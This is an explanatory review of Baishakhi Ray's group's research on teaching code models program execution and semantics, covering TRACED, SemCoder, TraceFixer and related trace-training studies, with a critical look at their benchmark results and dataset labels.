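# Baishakhi Ray's work on teaching code models program execution and semantics

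## The argument that code text alone does not teach a model what programs do

Baishakhi Ray is an associate professor of computer science at Columbia University. She directs the ARiSE Lab (AI for Reliable and Intelligent Software Engineering) and works with Amazon's Agentic AI team as an Amazon Scholar. Much of her group's research is on code models, which are language models trained to read or write code.

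Most code models learn from source code and the writing around it, such as comments and documentation, with no record of what happened when the code ran. Ray and her co-authors hold that models trained this way learn more about how programs look than about what they do, which computer scientists call program semantics, and that adding records of real runs to the training helps. Yangruibo Ding, then Ray's doctoral student and now an assistant professor at UCLA, led the two main training experiments, TRACED (2023) and SemCoder (2024).

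### What a run adds to the text

A very small Python function is enough to introduce the terms.

```
1  def f(x):
2      y = x * 2
3      if y > 6:
4          y = y - 1
5      return y
```

These five lines are the text. Suppose someone runs the function with x = 3. Line 2 sets y to 6. Line 3 checks whether 6 is greater than 6. It is not, so the run skips line 4, and line 5 returns 6 as the output.

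| Line | Did it run? | Program state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | x = 3 |
| 2 | yes | x = 3, y = 6 |
| 3 | yes, and the test fails | x = 3, y = 6 |
| 4 | no | |
| 5 | yes | x = 3, y = 6; the function returns 6 |

The right-hand column gives the program state, the values of all variables at one moment of the run. In *TRACED*, Ding, Steenhoek and colleagues (2023) compare it to the values a programmer sees after pausing a program in a debugger. The whole table is an execution trace, a record of which lines ran and what values the variables took. Researchers test how well a model understands execution by asking it to predict outputs or inputs without running the program. In output prediction, the model gets the function and x = 3 and must answer 6. In input prediction, it gets the function and the output 6 and must find an input that produces it. More than one input may work, as 3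 and 3.5 both do here.

Changing one character, the 6 in line 3, to a 5 makes the test succeed for x = 3, so line 4 runs and the output is 5. The change affects no other whole-number input, because y is always even. The two versions look almost the same, and a tester who tried 2 and 10 would conclude that they behave identically. Conversely, the function below shares little text with the original but returns the same result for every number.

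```
def g(n):
    return n + n - 1 if n > 3 else n + n
```

*Automatic Programming* (Lyu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes a faulty Java function written by Codex, an early OpenAI code model. The function should delete as few characters as possible from a string so that no character appears three times in a row. It moves along the string with a counter, starting at position 2 (the third character), and deletes any character that equals the two before it. It then moves the counter back by 2 instead of 1. On most strings this does no harm. On "aaa", the function deletes the third letter and sets the counter to 0, the loop raises it to 1, and the next comparison tries to read the character at position −1. That position does not exist, so the program crashes, as it will on any string that opens with three equal characters. The faulty statement looks ordinary, so one has to follow the values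 to find the problem.

Some facts about a program's behaviour can be established without running it, however. In *SemCoder*, Ding, Peng and colleagues (2024) distinguish concrete semantics, the effects of a particular execution, from abstract semantics, the facts that hold across executions. For example, it is a concrete fact that f returns 6 for x = 3, and an abstract fact that it returns an odd number for every whole number above 3. A careful reader can establish the abstract fact from the code text alone.

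### From machine instructions to source code

Ray's group first made the argument about compiled programs, which consist of machine instructions. These programs usually lack variable names and keep values in registers, the processor's small storage slots. In *Trex*, Pei, Xuan and colleagues (2020) objected that existing tools for matching similar functions learned only from static code. They started each function with random values in its registers and memory, recorded the values as it ran, hid random parts of the record and trained a model to fill them in. They then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a narrower set of examples, to recognise functions that behave alike from the instructions alone. Trex beat the best earlier systems by 7.8% across processor types and by 14.3% on deliberately disguised code, and it helped find 16 vulnerabilities in device firmware that no previous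 study had disclosed. In *StateFormer*, Pei, Guan and colleagues (2021) wanted to recover the data types lost in compilation. They gave the model all the instructions but only a few register values, and trained it to work out the rest both forwards and backwards through the run. They credit this training with a 33% gain in accuracy. In *NeuDep*, Pei, She and colleagues (2022) added memory addresses so that the model could predict whether two instructions access the same location. They report 1.5 times the precision of the best earlier method and 3.5 times its speed.

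This earlier work also explains most clearly how text might mislead a model. A model trained to connect instructions with answers will use any pattern that works often enough. Pei and colleagues give an example in Trex, where one piece of code computes an address as eax + 4 and another as eax + eax × 2. The two agree only because an earlier instruction set the register eax to 2. A model could match them on their shared words and be right without taking that value into account. If eax held 3, the texts would be just as similar, but the addresses would be 7 and 9. NeuDep reports a failure of this kind. An earlier system trained on static code judged that two instructions used different regions of memory, possibly because one of them used a register that normally points to the stack, a program's working area. In this function, preceding instructions had put an ordinary number in that register,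 and both instructions used the same address.

Ding and colleagues extended the argument to source code in TRACED. They wrote that existing models treat programs as static text, sometimes with a diagram of the program's structure added, while many deeper properties "only manifest when the code is executed". They expected missing these properties to matter most for tasks such as vulnerability detection, where a developer needs to know whether a dangerous line can run and which values can reach it.

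Their opening example is a short C program that reads two numbers and takes one branch if the second is positive and another if it is not. They prompted Codex, in comments beside the branches, to predict whether each would run. Its answer was wrong even when they added a comment stating that the second number was −1. They then fine-tuned UniXcoder, a smaller Microsoft model, on questions of this type. It predicted that neither branch would run, which is impossible because any valid input must trigger one of them.

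In SemCoder, Ding and colleagues direct the same criticism at larger models. They blame "reliance on static text data" for the models' weak grasp of what programs do, and link that weakness to poor results in debugging and repair. They also cite other researchers' finding that code models struggled to use execution traces even when the traces were part of the question. Giving a model a trace may therefore help little unless the model has learned to interpret traces.

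The US National Science Foundation is funding a project by Ray and Wei Le of Iowa State University, a co-author of TRACED, on a similar premise. It runs from October 2023 to September 2027, with a total budget of $1.2 million according to Iowa State University's profile *Wei Le*. The project description, which Columbia University publishes, states that even the best deep learning models of the time grasped program semantics too poorly. The researchers hold this responsible for models that miss bugs or raise false alarms, do poorly on unfamiliar projects and change their answers after small edits to the code. They plan three lines of work:

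- combining models with static analysis, which derives facts about a program without running it;
- using execution traces to guide training;
- identifying the misleading features that models rely on, and using causal learning to discourage that reliance.

Only the work on traces involves running programs, so Ray and Le evidently do not regard missing execution data as the whole problem.

Ray's own public statements are broader and milder than the joint papers. In a conference keynote, *Towards Code-Aware AI Models for Code*, Ray (2023) proposed building models by "leveraging different static and dynamic code properties" to generate code, find bugs and analyse security. Static properties can be read from the code's text, while dynamic properties appear when the program runs. The version of her abstract in *Today*, a seminar notice by Timor (2023), adds, as a practical motive, that developers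 spend half their time finding and fixing bugs, which costs the world economy about $1.1 trillion. Ray (2025) kept the sentence about static and dynamic properties unchanged in the abstract for *Towards Code-Aware Code Models*, a talk at the University of Washington. She does not say in any of these abstracts that text-only training fails.

In an article on automatic programming, Lyu, Ray and three colleagues name a lack of "awareness of program semantics", including the values that variables take during a run, as one reason why code models fail on complex tasks. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, Jain's 2026 dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, starts from a similar observation, that models train on large amounts of static code with limited supervision about how it behaves at run time.

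### Three claims that need different evidence

The papers often make three claims together: that models trained on text predict runtime behaviour badly, that the cause is a lack of execution data, and that training on execution improves prediction and also helps with writing, repairing and securing code. A reader can accept any one of these claims and doubt the others.

To show that models predict badly, researchers need to test them on many programs they did not see in training, and run those programs to get the correct answers. They also need to compare the models with simple guesses, because always answering that a branch will run may already score fairly well. The results apply only to the models tested. The C program in TRACED shows that two models of the time could fail on simple logic, but it is little evidence of how often they failed and no evidence about later models. The fine-tuning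 of UniXcoder answers one possible objection, that the model failed only because it had never been trained on questions of that form.

It is harder to show that training on text alone causes the problem. An improvement from execution data would not prove that its absence was the cause, just as aspirin relieving a headache does not prove that a lack of aspirin caused it. The most useful experiment would train two copies of one model on the same programs for the same length of time, and give only one of them data from running those programs. Without that control, an improvement might come from additional training or cleaner examples. Researchers would also need to rule out other explanations, such as the models being too small or having had no practice working through a program step by step. Code text also contains some information about behaviour, since source files often include tests that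 state the expected output.

Lyu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 could all repair the Java function that crashes on "aaa" after a request as vague as "fix the issue please". OpenAI and Google have not fully disclosed what those models trained on, so we can't tell from the repairs whether execution data played a part. Greater size and broader training are obvious alternative explanations. GPT-4's explanation, as abridged in the article, gives the right correction but never mentions the request for position −1, so a correct repair is weak evidence that a model has traced the program's execution. To address unreliable code, Lyu and colleagues recommend better training data, static analysis, step-by-step reasoning with self-debugging, and formally verified code, but not training on execution traces.

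Better prediction and better programming need separate tests, because a model might improve at stating what a function returns and remain just as likely to write a faulty one. Vulnerability detection is even further from predicting execution, because the model typically receives a function with no input and so has no particular run to predict. The results on compiled programs are encouraging, because the models learned from recorded values and then did better at other tasks from the instructions alone. Source code is a harder setting, though, because its variables have more complicated types and values than machine registers do, as Ding and colleagues point out in TRACED.

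Running code while a model works on its answer can also help, without any change to the model's training. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (Pujar, Ceka and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Ray co-wrote, reviews 68 works, including many systems that execute a model's draft and return the result for correction. On several code-writing benchmarks, these systems tended to outperform methods that only prompt the model to plan or reason first. Pujar, Ceka and colleagues hypothesize that this is because execution is a deterministic check, which eliminates a faulty draft however plausible the reasoning behind it. Their comparisons use scores from separate papers with different prompts, computing budgets and test procedures, and most of those papers report no margin of error.

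A model that can run its code has less need to predict what the code will do. Prediction is still useful when running the code is impractical, for example when it is an incomplete fragment or a function whose valid inputs nobody knows. Prediction can also be useful when the alternative is too slow. Pei and colleagues note in NeuDep that one earlier method, which sampled a compiled program's possible paths and analysed each in turn, could take more than 12 hours on a single program.

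## Training on recorded runs: TRACED and later trace experiments

TRACED, which Ding and colleagues presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2024, is an execution-aware pre-training method for small code models. It includes facts from execution traces in the general training a model receives before any specific task. The model is given a program and an input, and learns to predict which lines will run and what values the variables will take. The traces supply only the correct answers, so the trained model can make its predictions without running the program or seeing a trace.

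### Recording and simplifying the runs

The programs came from CodeNet, IBM's collection of solutions to online programming contests, which also supplies inputs for each problem. Of the 1,900 problems with solutions in C, Ding and colleagues used 1,805 for training and held out 95 for testing, so that no test program solved a problem used in training. They compiled each program with optimisation switched off, because optimisation may remove variables. They then stepped through it line by line in a debugger and logged the value of every variable in scope. They took at most 200 runs per problem, for a total of 121,319 traces.

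TRACED simplifies its execution traces in two ways. It keeps only the values from the last time each line ran, and it replaces exact values with 30 categories, because exact values vary too widely for a model to find patterns in them. Whole numbers, for example, fall into five categories: zero, positive up to 10,000, positive above 10,000, and the two negative equivalents. A version of the model trained on exact values did worse at predicting which branches would run.

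The paper illustrates this with a program that computes a factorial. Here are its main lines, run with the input 4:

```
1   int x, y;
2   x = atoi(argv[1]);      // reads the input
3   if (x < 0) {
4       y = -1;
5       return y;
6   }
7   y = 1;
8   for (int i = 1; i <= x; i++)
9       y *= i;
10  return y;
```

| Line | Value of y | What the model must predict for y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,767 | line runs; large positive |
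| 4 | none | line does not run; unknown |
| 7 | 1 | line runs; regular positive |
| 9 | 24 | line runs; regular positive |

Line 1 reserves memory for y without setting it, so y holds whatever number was left there. Line 9 runs four times, setting y to 1, 2, 6 and then 24, and the trace keeps only the 24. Because 1 and 24 fall in the same coarse category, a model can label every variable correctly without computing that the factorial of 4 is 24. When Ding and colleagues report that a model predicted a value, they mean that it predicted the value's category.

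### The three training losses

TRACED has 12 layers and starts from the weights of UniXcoder, the Microsoft model that failed on the two-branch C program. Training reduces three losses, which are numbers that grow as predictions get worse:

- **Code text:** The model restores the 15% of code tokens (words or pieces of words) that the training procedure hides. L_text = Σ −log P(c | r), summed over the hidden tokens c.
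- **Program state:** For each appearance of a variable, the model predicts the data type d (such as array), the value type t (such as integer) and the value category q. L_state = Σ −log P(d, t, q | r).
- **Coverage:** For each appearance of a variable, the model predicts whether its line runs. L_cov = Σ −log P(cov | r).

In each formula, r is the model's internal representation of the token, and P is the probability the model gives the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. The total loss is the unweighted sum of the three terms, L = L_text + L_state + L_cov.

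Ding and colleagues show the effect on a faulty program that should repeat a loop n times but never sets n. In the recorded run, n happened to hold −32,767, so the loop did not run. After fine-tuning on value prediction, TRACED correctly labelled n "negative large", while UniXcoder predicted "zero". Using an unset variable is a real bug and a common type of vulnerability. But the code does not determine what an unset variable will contain, and in the factorial program the leftover number was positive. TRACED has probably learned that unset variables tended to hold extreme values on the machine that recorded the traces. Learning this pattern is useful for spotting the bug, but it is different from following the program's logic.

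### How much of the gain comes from execution

In the main experiment, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned each model to predict branches and values, then tested it on runs from the 95 held-out problems. They also ran an ablation, training versions with parts of the method removed to see what each part contributed. One version trained on the same programs with only the code-text loss.

| Model | Every branch right (%) | Every value category right (%) |
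|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 63.7 | 39.3 |
| Trained further on code text only | 65.6 | 43.0 |
| TRACED without the coverage loss | 66.1 | 46.7 |
| TRACED without the program-state loss | 69.0 | 44.0 |
| TRACED | 71.6 | 49.2 |

In the abstract, Ding and colleagues report relative improvements over UniXcoder of 12.4% on paths and 25.2% on values. These are gains of 7.9 and 9.9 percentage points. The text-only version accounts for 1.9 and 3.7 of those points. The execution losses account for the remaining 6.0 and 6.2, or about three-quarters of the gain on paths and a little under two-thirds of the gain on values.

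This is close to the controlled comparison needed to separate the effect of execution data from that of extra training, but every model in the table, including UniXcoder, was fine-tuned on recorded runs. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of training on such data earlier and for longer, and cannot show how a model with no execution data would perform.

The gains are also rather narrow, because each loss mainly improved the skill it trained. A model that learned values but not coverage predicted 66.1% of paths, barely more than the text-only version. One that learned coverage but not values was a point better than the text-only version at predicting values.

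### Finding clones and vulnerabilities

If execution training gives a model a better general grasp of programs, it should also help with tasks that involve no particular run. Ding and colleagues tested TRACED on two such tasks. In clone retrieval, the model receives one solution to a programming problem and must find the other 499 among 12,000 programs. TRACED scored 91.2 against UniXcoder's 89.5 on a measure that rewards ranking correct matches near the top. In vulnerability detection, the model labels a single function as vulnerable or not.

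| Dataset | Measure | UniXcoder | CodeT5 | TRACED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal | F1 | 47.4 | 46.5 | 50.4 |
| Devign | accuracy (%) | 65.3 | 64.4 | 65.9 |
| D2A | accuracy (%) | 61.2 | 62.1 | 62.1 |

F1 combines the share of a model's alarms that are correct with the share of vulnerable functions it catches. CodeT5, which tied with TRACED on D2A, was trained on text and is about twice TRACED's size.

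Ding and colleagues did not test the text-only version on these tasks, so the clone result could come partly from extra training on contest programs, which also make up the clone test.

The gain on Devign is too small to mean much. The test set has 2,732 functions, so 0.6 points is about 16 functions. A score near 66% would typically vary by about 0.9 points depending on which functions were chosen for the test (the standard error, √(0.66 × 0.34 / 2,732)). Both models were tested on the same functions, so a more precise comparison would count the functions that only one of them got right. A lead of 16 would be convincing only if there were fewer than about 67 such functions, which is unlikely for two models that are each wrong about a third of the time.

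### What was wrong with the vulnerability datasets

The labels were a bigger problem. Ray co-wrote *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at ICSE 2025. Three of the researchers manually checked 50 Devign functions labelled vulnerable and found that only 24% of the labels were correct. Devign's creators had recruited people to pick out commits (saved changes to a project's code) that fixed security flaws, but many of the chosen commits fixed no such flaw. The creators then labelled every function changed in those commits as vulnerable, although programmers often adjust harmless code in the same commit.

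ReVeal uses the same rule about changed functions. Ding and colleagues did not measure ReVeal's error rate, but they cite an earlier estimate that only 25% to 60% of the "vulnerable" labels in four other automatically labelled datasets were correct. They did not examine D2A, which also takes its labels from bug-fixing commits and could have similar labelling errors.

As a rough calculation, suppose half the functions in Devign are labeled "vulnerable", 24% of those labels are right, and all the "not vulnerable" labels are right. A perfect detector would then match 12% + 50% = 62% of the labels, which is less than TRACED's 65.9%. The 24% comes from a sample of only 50, so the true figure could be several points higher or lower. Even so, a higher score on Devign is hardly evidence of better detection, and the three-point gain on ReVeal is also hard to interpret.

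Ding and colleagues then built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions. They labeled a function vulnerable only if it was the only one changed in a security fix, or if the vulnerability's public record pointed to it. Manual checks found 86% of the labels correct under the first rule and 92% under the second. They also trained models on older code and tested them on newer code, as a user would have to.

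UniXcoder, the model TRACED was built from, had an F1 of 65.5 on BigVul, a popular older dataset. Its F1 fell to 21.4 when it was trained and tested on PrimeVul. When the researchers allowed it false alarms on at most 0.5% of harmless functions, it missed 89% of the vulnerable ones. They also tested it on 564 pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, and it labelled both correctly in 1.6% of pairs. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, got 12.9% of pairs right, while random guessing would get 22.7%. These models date from 2024 or earlier.

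The pairs would be a good test for TRACED, because the two versions look similar but behave differently. Ding and colleagues tested seven models on PrimeVul, but not TRACED. It might not do well, because its traces come only from runs that finished without an error, whereas many vulnerabilities show up in runs that crash. A function's safety may also depend on code elsewhere in the program, such as an earlier check on its inputs, and then no model could determine it from the function alone.

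### Showing the model a trace

TRACED uses traces only in training. In the same period, Ray, Ding and Michael Pradel of the University of Stuttgart worked on *TraceFixer* (Bouzenia, Ding and colleagues, 2023), which takes a trace as input each time it repairs a bug. *TraceFixer* assumes that a programmer has already found the faulty line. The model receives that line, the surrounding code, up to three recorded steps of the run and the state the programmer wanted.

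In one example from a DeepMind project, the faulty line is `ports = [start_port + p for p in range(5)]`. In the recorded run, `start_port` is 88, so the line produces the list 88, 89, 90, 91, 92. The code alone doesn't show that this is one port too many, but the programmer states that the list should stop at 91, and the model changes `range(5)` to `range(4)`.

To get enough training data, Bouzenia and colleagues trained a second model on real bug fixes in reverse, so that it learned to insert realistic bugs into working Python programs. On 500 CodeNet test bugs, TraceFixer's first suggestion was correct 63% of the time, against 50% for the same kind of model given only the code. On 20 real bugs, each model fixed two with its first suggestion. With ten suggestions, TraceFixer fixed ten and the code-only model fixed six.

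The comparison adds two kinds of information at once, the trace and the desired state. The desired state may well account for most of the improvement, since in the ports example it almost reveals the answer. The results show that a model can use facts about a run when someone supplies them, but not that it could have worked them out itself.

### Traces in larger models

TRACED's model has roughly 110 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. By 2025, researchers were training models many times larger on traces. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on more than 1.5 million runs of about 300,000 Python functions. They tested output prediction on CruxEval, a set of 800 short functions.

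Without this training, the model got 37.8% right. Training on inputs and final outputs raised that to 49.3%. Training on line-by-line traces raised it further, to 78.7% or 79.7% for models that wrote out a running record of every step. Models that kept only the current state scored 73.3% when they moved one line at a time and 60.8% when they could skip lines. All of these trace models keep exact values, unlike TRACED. They also write out intermediate states before they answer, 11 or 12 lines on average in the two best formats, while the output-only model has to answer at once. Their lead of up to 30 points over that model therefore reflects both what they learned from the traces and the benefit of working step by step. For about 3% of the functions, the models with a running record reached the right output through a trace that contained a mistake.

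In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) scaled this approach up to train Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The team traced more than 120 million Python functions and collected 3 million records of AI agents trying to fix or complete real software projects, including the commands the agents ran and the responses they got. It used both kinds of data in a middle stage of training, between general text and fine-tuning.

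The team tested how much each kind of data contributed using smaller models with 8 billion parameters, all trained on the same total amount of text. CruxEval also tests input prediction. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems reported in open-source projects for a model to fix. Its scores here are pass@1, the share of problems solved with a single answer.

| Data in the middle stage | Output prediction (%) | Input prediction (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
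|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three added sets | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Code changes and traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| Code changes, traces and agent records | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

Adding traces improved output prediction by 29 points and input prediction by almost 6, but it made no real difference to fixing real software, where the score went from 18.6% to 18.4%, or about one problem in 500. The later gain came from the agent records, which also contain the results of running code but show work on whole projects. *CWM* reports that traces did not affect the SWE-bench results, but *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey, cites these experiments as showing that traces and runnable environments "can directly improve downstream task performance". For software repair, that is true only of the environments. In the traces' favour,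 they took up part of a fixed training budget without noticeably lowering the repair score.

The full Code World Model also had no clear advantage over Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, in judging whether programs ever stop. On 230 small programs, the Meta team found that both models scored about 94% when they could reason first. When they had to answer directly, Code World Model scored 37% and Qwen3-32B scored 49%. Always answering "it stops" would have scored 50%.

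*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines where Code World Model's predicted traces go wrong. Strings were the main weakness, making up 46% of the outputs in CruxEval but 73% of the wrong answers. Rahmani then chained together string operations that the model got right about 95% of the time on their own. The model got only 25% of five-step chains right, compared with the roughly 79% expected if errors were independent. It made no mistakes on 70 five-step chains of operations on numbers, lists and other types.

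Rahmani's explanation is that models read text in chunks, and the same characters may be split differently depending on the text around them. The separator "-." is one chunk on its own but not inside "a-.-.b", so the model fails to find it there.

Long runs caused a different problem. In programs that repeatedly shuffled the values of five variables, accuracy fell sharply after 64 steps, mostly because the model wrote the wrong next line of the program. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model still had the right values 90% of the time after 128 steps.

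### A controlled study that found little benefit

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do Code Semantics Help?*, made the most direct challenge to training on traces. They fine-tuned three models of 6.7 to 9 billion parameters (DeepSeek-Coder, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2) on the same bug fixes, either without traces or with traces in one of five formats, including SemCoder's plain-language explanations.

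On a repair test of 378 functions, each model with its best trace format scored 0.3 to 1.3 points higher than its trace-free version, a difference of at most five functions. On CruxEval output prediction, traces changed scores by −2.4 to +4.0 points, and the standard error of a single score is about 1.8. Wang and colleagues conclude that traces have limited value for fine-tuning. They also added traces to the prompt while models were debugging their own code, which did not help in 36 of 56 comparisons.

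Their results for writing code are less negative than their summary suggests. They report that trace-free models had the best score in seven of nine comparisons. In five of those, the best model was the original with no fine-tuning, and in the other two it was a model that had not trained on the bug fixes. The proper control is a model trained on the same bug fixes without traces. Llama and Gemma models trained with traces beat that control in 26 of 30 comparisons, though often by little. DeepSeek-Coder did so in only 5 of 15.

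The fine-tuning also hurt performance somewhat. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, Gemma's score fell from 32.8% to 6.7% after training without traces and to between 8.0% and 13.0% after training with them, so the traces may only have limited the harm.

Wang and colleagues trained their models on datasets of 20 to 33 million tokens, in which traces were attached to bug fixes. Meta's middle training stage used 5 trillion tokens, nearly a third of them traces and agent records, and its models learned to predict whole runs. These differences in scale and task probably explain why output prediction improved so much in Meta's study and hardly changed in Wang's. Traces added almost nothing to code repair in either study.

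## Training models to explain a run in words: SemCoder

TRACED and Code World Model learned from traces in a fixed, machine-readable format. In SemCoder (NeurIPS 2024), Ding and colleagues instead trained a model on explanations in plain English. In their method, called monologue reasoning, the model explains what the code is for and describes what happens when it runs before giving an answer. The idea comes from rubber duck debugging, in which a programmer explains faulty code line by line to a toy duck and often notices the mistake while doing so.

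### Four descriptions of one function

The paper's main example is a function that receives a list of energies and finds where each distinct energy first appears, starting with the lowest. Shortened and with simpler variable names, it reads:

```
def unique_sorted_indices(energies):
    first_seen = {}
    for position, value in enumerate(energies):
        first_seen.setdefault(value, position)
    ordered = sorted(set(energies))
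    return [first_seen[v] for v in ordered]
```

Python counts positions from 0, and `setdefault` stores an energy's position only if the dictionary does not already contain that energy. For the input [10.5, 8.2, 10.5, 7.1, 8.2], the function returns [3, 1, 0].

In their conference slides, Ding and colleagues list four kinds of semantics that SemCoder should learn:

| Kind | What it describes | In this example |
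|---|---|---|
| Approximate | the program's purpose, as documentation would give it | find the first position of each distinct energy |
| Symbolic | the logic and control flow of the code itself | the six lines above |
| Operational | what each step does in a particular run | the second 10.5 changes nothing |
| Abstract | properties that hold for many inputs | the output has one entry per distinct energy |

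To predict a function's output, the model generates a forward monologue that summarises the function, lists its general properties and then simulates the run. The first two passes through the loop store 10.5 with position 0 and 8.2 with position 1 in a dictionary. On the third pass, 10.5 appears again, and the model writes that the dictionary stays the same because it already contains that value. The fourth pass stores 7.1 with position 3, and the fifth changes nothing. The model then sorts the energies into 7.1, 8.2 and 10.5, looks up their positions and answers [3, 1, 0].

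The model uses a backward monologue for input prediction, where it reasons from an output to a possible input. Many lists would produce [3, 1, 0], so the model can't recover the original one and instead reasons about constraints. The smallest energy must first appear at position 3, the middle one at position 1 and the largest at position 0. The model picks 1.0, 3.0 and 5.0, fills the empty position 2 with a second 5.0, and answers [5.0, 3.0, 5.0, 1.0]. The answer is correct, although it differs from the original list.

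### Where the monologues came from

The training programs come from PyX, a dataset of 32,489 Python problems with solutions that run. A language model wrote both, inspired by fragments of existing code. When Ding and colleagues ran the Python solutions in OSS-Instruct, an earlier dataset of this type, about 27% failed. For PyX, they ran every solution, asked the model to debug the failures and discarded those that still failed. They took the programs for the monologues from the simpler part of PyX, which consists of single functions that use only Python's built-in data types, involve no randomness and do not access files or other outside resources.

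OpenAI models (the paper names GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini) wrote the monologues. For a forward monologue, the model explained the run and predicted the output, and the researchers kept the text only if the prediction matched a real run. For a backward monologue, they ran the function on the input the model proposed and kept the text only if the function gave the required output. This filtering left 29,945 forward and 31,022 backward monologues.

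So running the code checked only each monologue's final answer, not the steps in between. When Ding and colleagues read some of the monologues, they found flawed steps that still led to correct answers. The published example also has an imprecise step, where the backward monologue proposes filling the rest of the list with duplicates of the chosen values. A second 5.0 or 3.0 at position 2 works, but a 1.0 there would change the output to [2, 1, 0].

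The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of DeepSeekCoder, an open code model with 6.7 billion parameters, on the code-writing problems and both kinds of monologue together. The model learned to predict each token of the code or monologue from everything before it:

L = Σ −log P(wₜ | prompt, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the token at position t. A second version, SemCoder-S, was also trained on about 120,000 examples from Evol-Instruct, a general set of programming instructions.

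### What improved

Ding and colleagues report the following pass@1 scores. HumanEval consists of 164 short Python functions to write from a description. The execution part of LiveCodeBench tests output prediction.

| Test | DeepSeekCoder (%) | SemCoder (%) | SemCoder-S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CruxEval output, reasoning first | 41.2 | 65.1 | 63.9 |
| CruxEval input, reasoning first | 39.5 | 62.5 | 63.6 |
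| CruxEval output, answer only | 43.6 | 47.9 | 46.6 |
| CruxEval input, answer only | 42.2 | 46.9 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench execution, answer only | 44.5 | 38.0 | 40.7 |
| HumanEval | 47.6 | 73.2 | 79.3 |

A table in the paper's appendix lists lower CruxEval scores for SemCoder with reasoning, 56.6% for predicting outputs and 52.6% for predicting inputs. These scores match those in an earlier version of the paper.

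The gains of more than 20 points on CruxEval depend on the model writing out its reasoning. Without this monologue, SemCoder is only 4 or 5 points better on CruxEval than the model it started from, and 6.5 points worse on LiveCodeBench. With a monologue, it scores 59.7% on LiveCodeBench. Ding and colleagues took the smaller CruxEval gains as a sign that the model had absorbed some awareness of execution that it could use without a monologue, but the LiveCodeBench drop counts against that interpretation. The training did teach the model to reason usefully, not just at greater length, since DeepSeekCoder did slightly worse on CruxEval when it reasoned first.

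Less of the improvement on HumanEval comes from monologues than it appears from the table. DeepSeekCoder's base version had no training in following instructions, and almost any such training raises its score. Other researchers built Magicoder-S-DS from the same base with OSS-Instruct and Evol-Instruct data but no monologues, and it scored 76.8%. SemCoder-S solved four more of the 164 problems.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether training only on code that runs helps. A model trained on PyX's code-writing problems scored 70.1% on HumanEval, against 66.5% for one trained on the Python part of OSS-Instruct. Both scored 78.6% on MBPP, another set of short programming problems. The researchers conclude that executable code does not necessarily make a model better at writing code, and that they needed it mainly to obtain the monologues. SemCoder scored 73.2% on HumanEval and 79.9% on MBPP,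 solving about five more problems on each test than the model trained only on PyX's code-writing problems. The gain in code writing from the monologues is therefore small and well within the margin of error.

### Monologues against traces

In an ablation, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned copies of DeepSeekCoder on the same programs but replaced the monologues with traces in one of three formats:

- **Scratchpad:** a copy of the code in which each line carries a comment listing every value its variables took.
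- **NExT-style trace:** similar comments, but numbered in the order the changes happened, and with the middle passes of a loop left out. The format comes from Ni, Allamanis and colleagues (2024), in *NExT*.
- **Concise trace:** a list of lines in the order they ran, with only the values that changed.

The earlier version of the paper gives results for input prediction and for direct answers as well.

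| Training format | Output, final version (%) | Output, earlier version (%) | Output, earlier version, answer only (%) | Input, earlier version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad | 50.6 | 52.8 | 45.6 | 22.2 |
| NExT-style trace | 50.9 | 52.8 | 45.2 | 33.6 |
| Concise trace | 55.6 | 51.1 | 45.1 | 22.1 |
| Monologue | 63.5 | 55.0 | 46.0 | 53.6 |

Ding and colleagues think the reason is that traces list program states without showing how one leads to the next. In the energies example, the concise trace has an empty entry for the `setdefault` line on the third pass through the loop, and the model has to infer why. The monologue includes the reason, which is that 10.5 is already in the dictionary.

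For input prediction, they add a second explanation. A trace must contain exact values, so a model writing one backwards has to choose a single earlier state even when many are possible. In a monologue, the model can write that the list before sorting held 10.5 and 8.2 twice each and 7.1 once, in an unknown order. The scores support this explanation. The trace-trained models got 49% to 50% of inputs right when they answered directly, and did much worse when they wrote out a backward trace first.

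### Better semantics or a better teacher?

The evidence on output prediction is harder to interpret. OpenAI's models wrote the monologues, while the traces came from a Python interpreter, so the ablation changes the source of the training data as well as its format. Some of the advantage of training on monologues may come from learning a stronger model's reasoning, rather than from how well English conveys program semantics. Monologues also open with a summary of the function, which gives the model more text to work with before it answers.

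In the earlier version of the paper, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the monologues, and they beat the best trace format by only 2.2 points on output prediction, which could easily be chance. In the final version, GPT-4o-mini wrote them, and the lead was 7.9 points. The stronger teacher is a plausible reason for the larger lead, though other parts of the training may have changed too. However, the earlier SemCoder predicted 52.6% of CruxEval inputs correctly, against 50.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo, so a model that learns only from its teacher's successful answers can evidently do a little better than the teacher.

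In the answer-only column, all four formats score between 45.1% and 46.0%, so training on monologues gave the model no more usable knowledge of execution than training on traces did. Monologues do better only when the model writes out its reasoning. English may be easier for the model to reason in because it has read a great deal of English and very few traces. *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a similar reason for not training on raw traces, and warns that doing so could make a model forget other reasoning skills.

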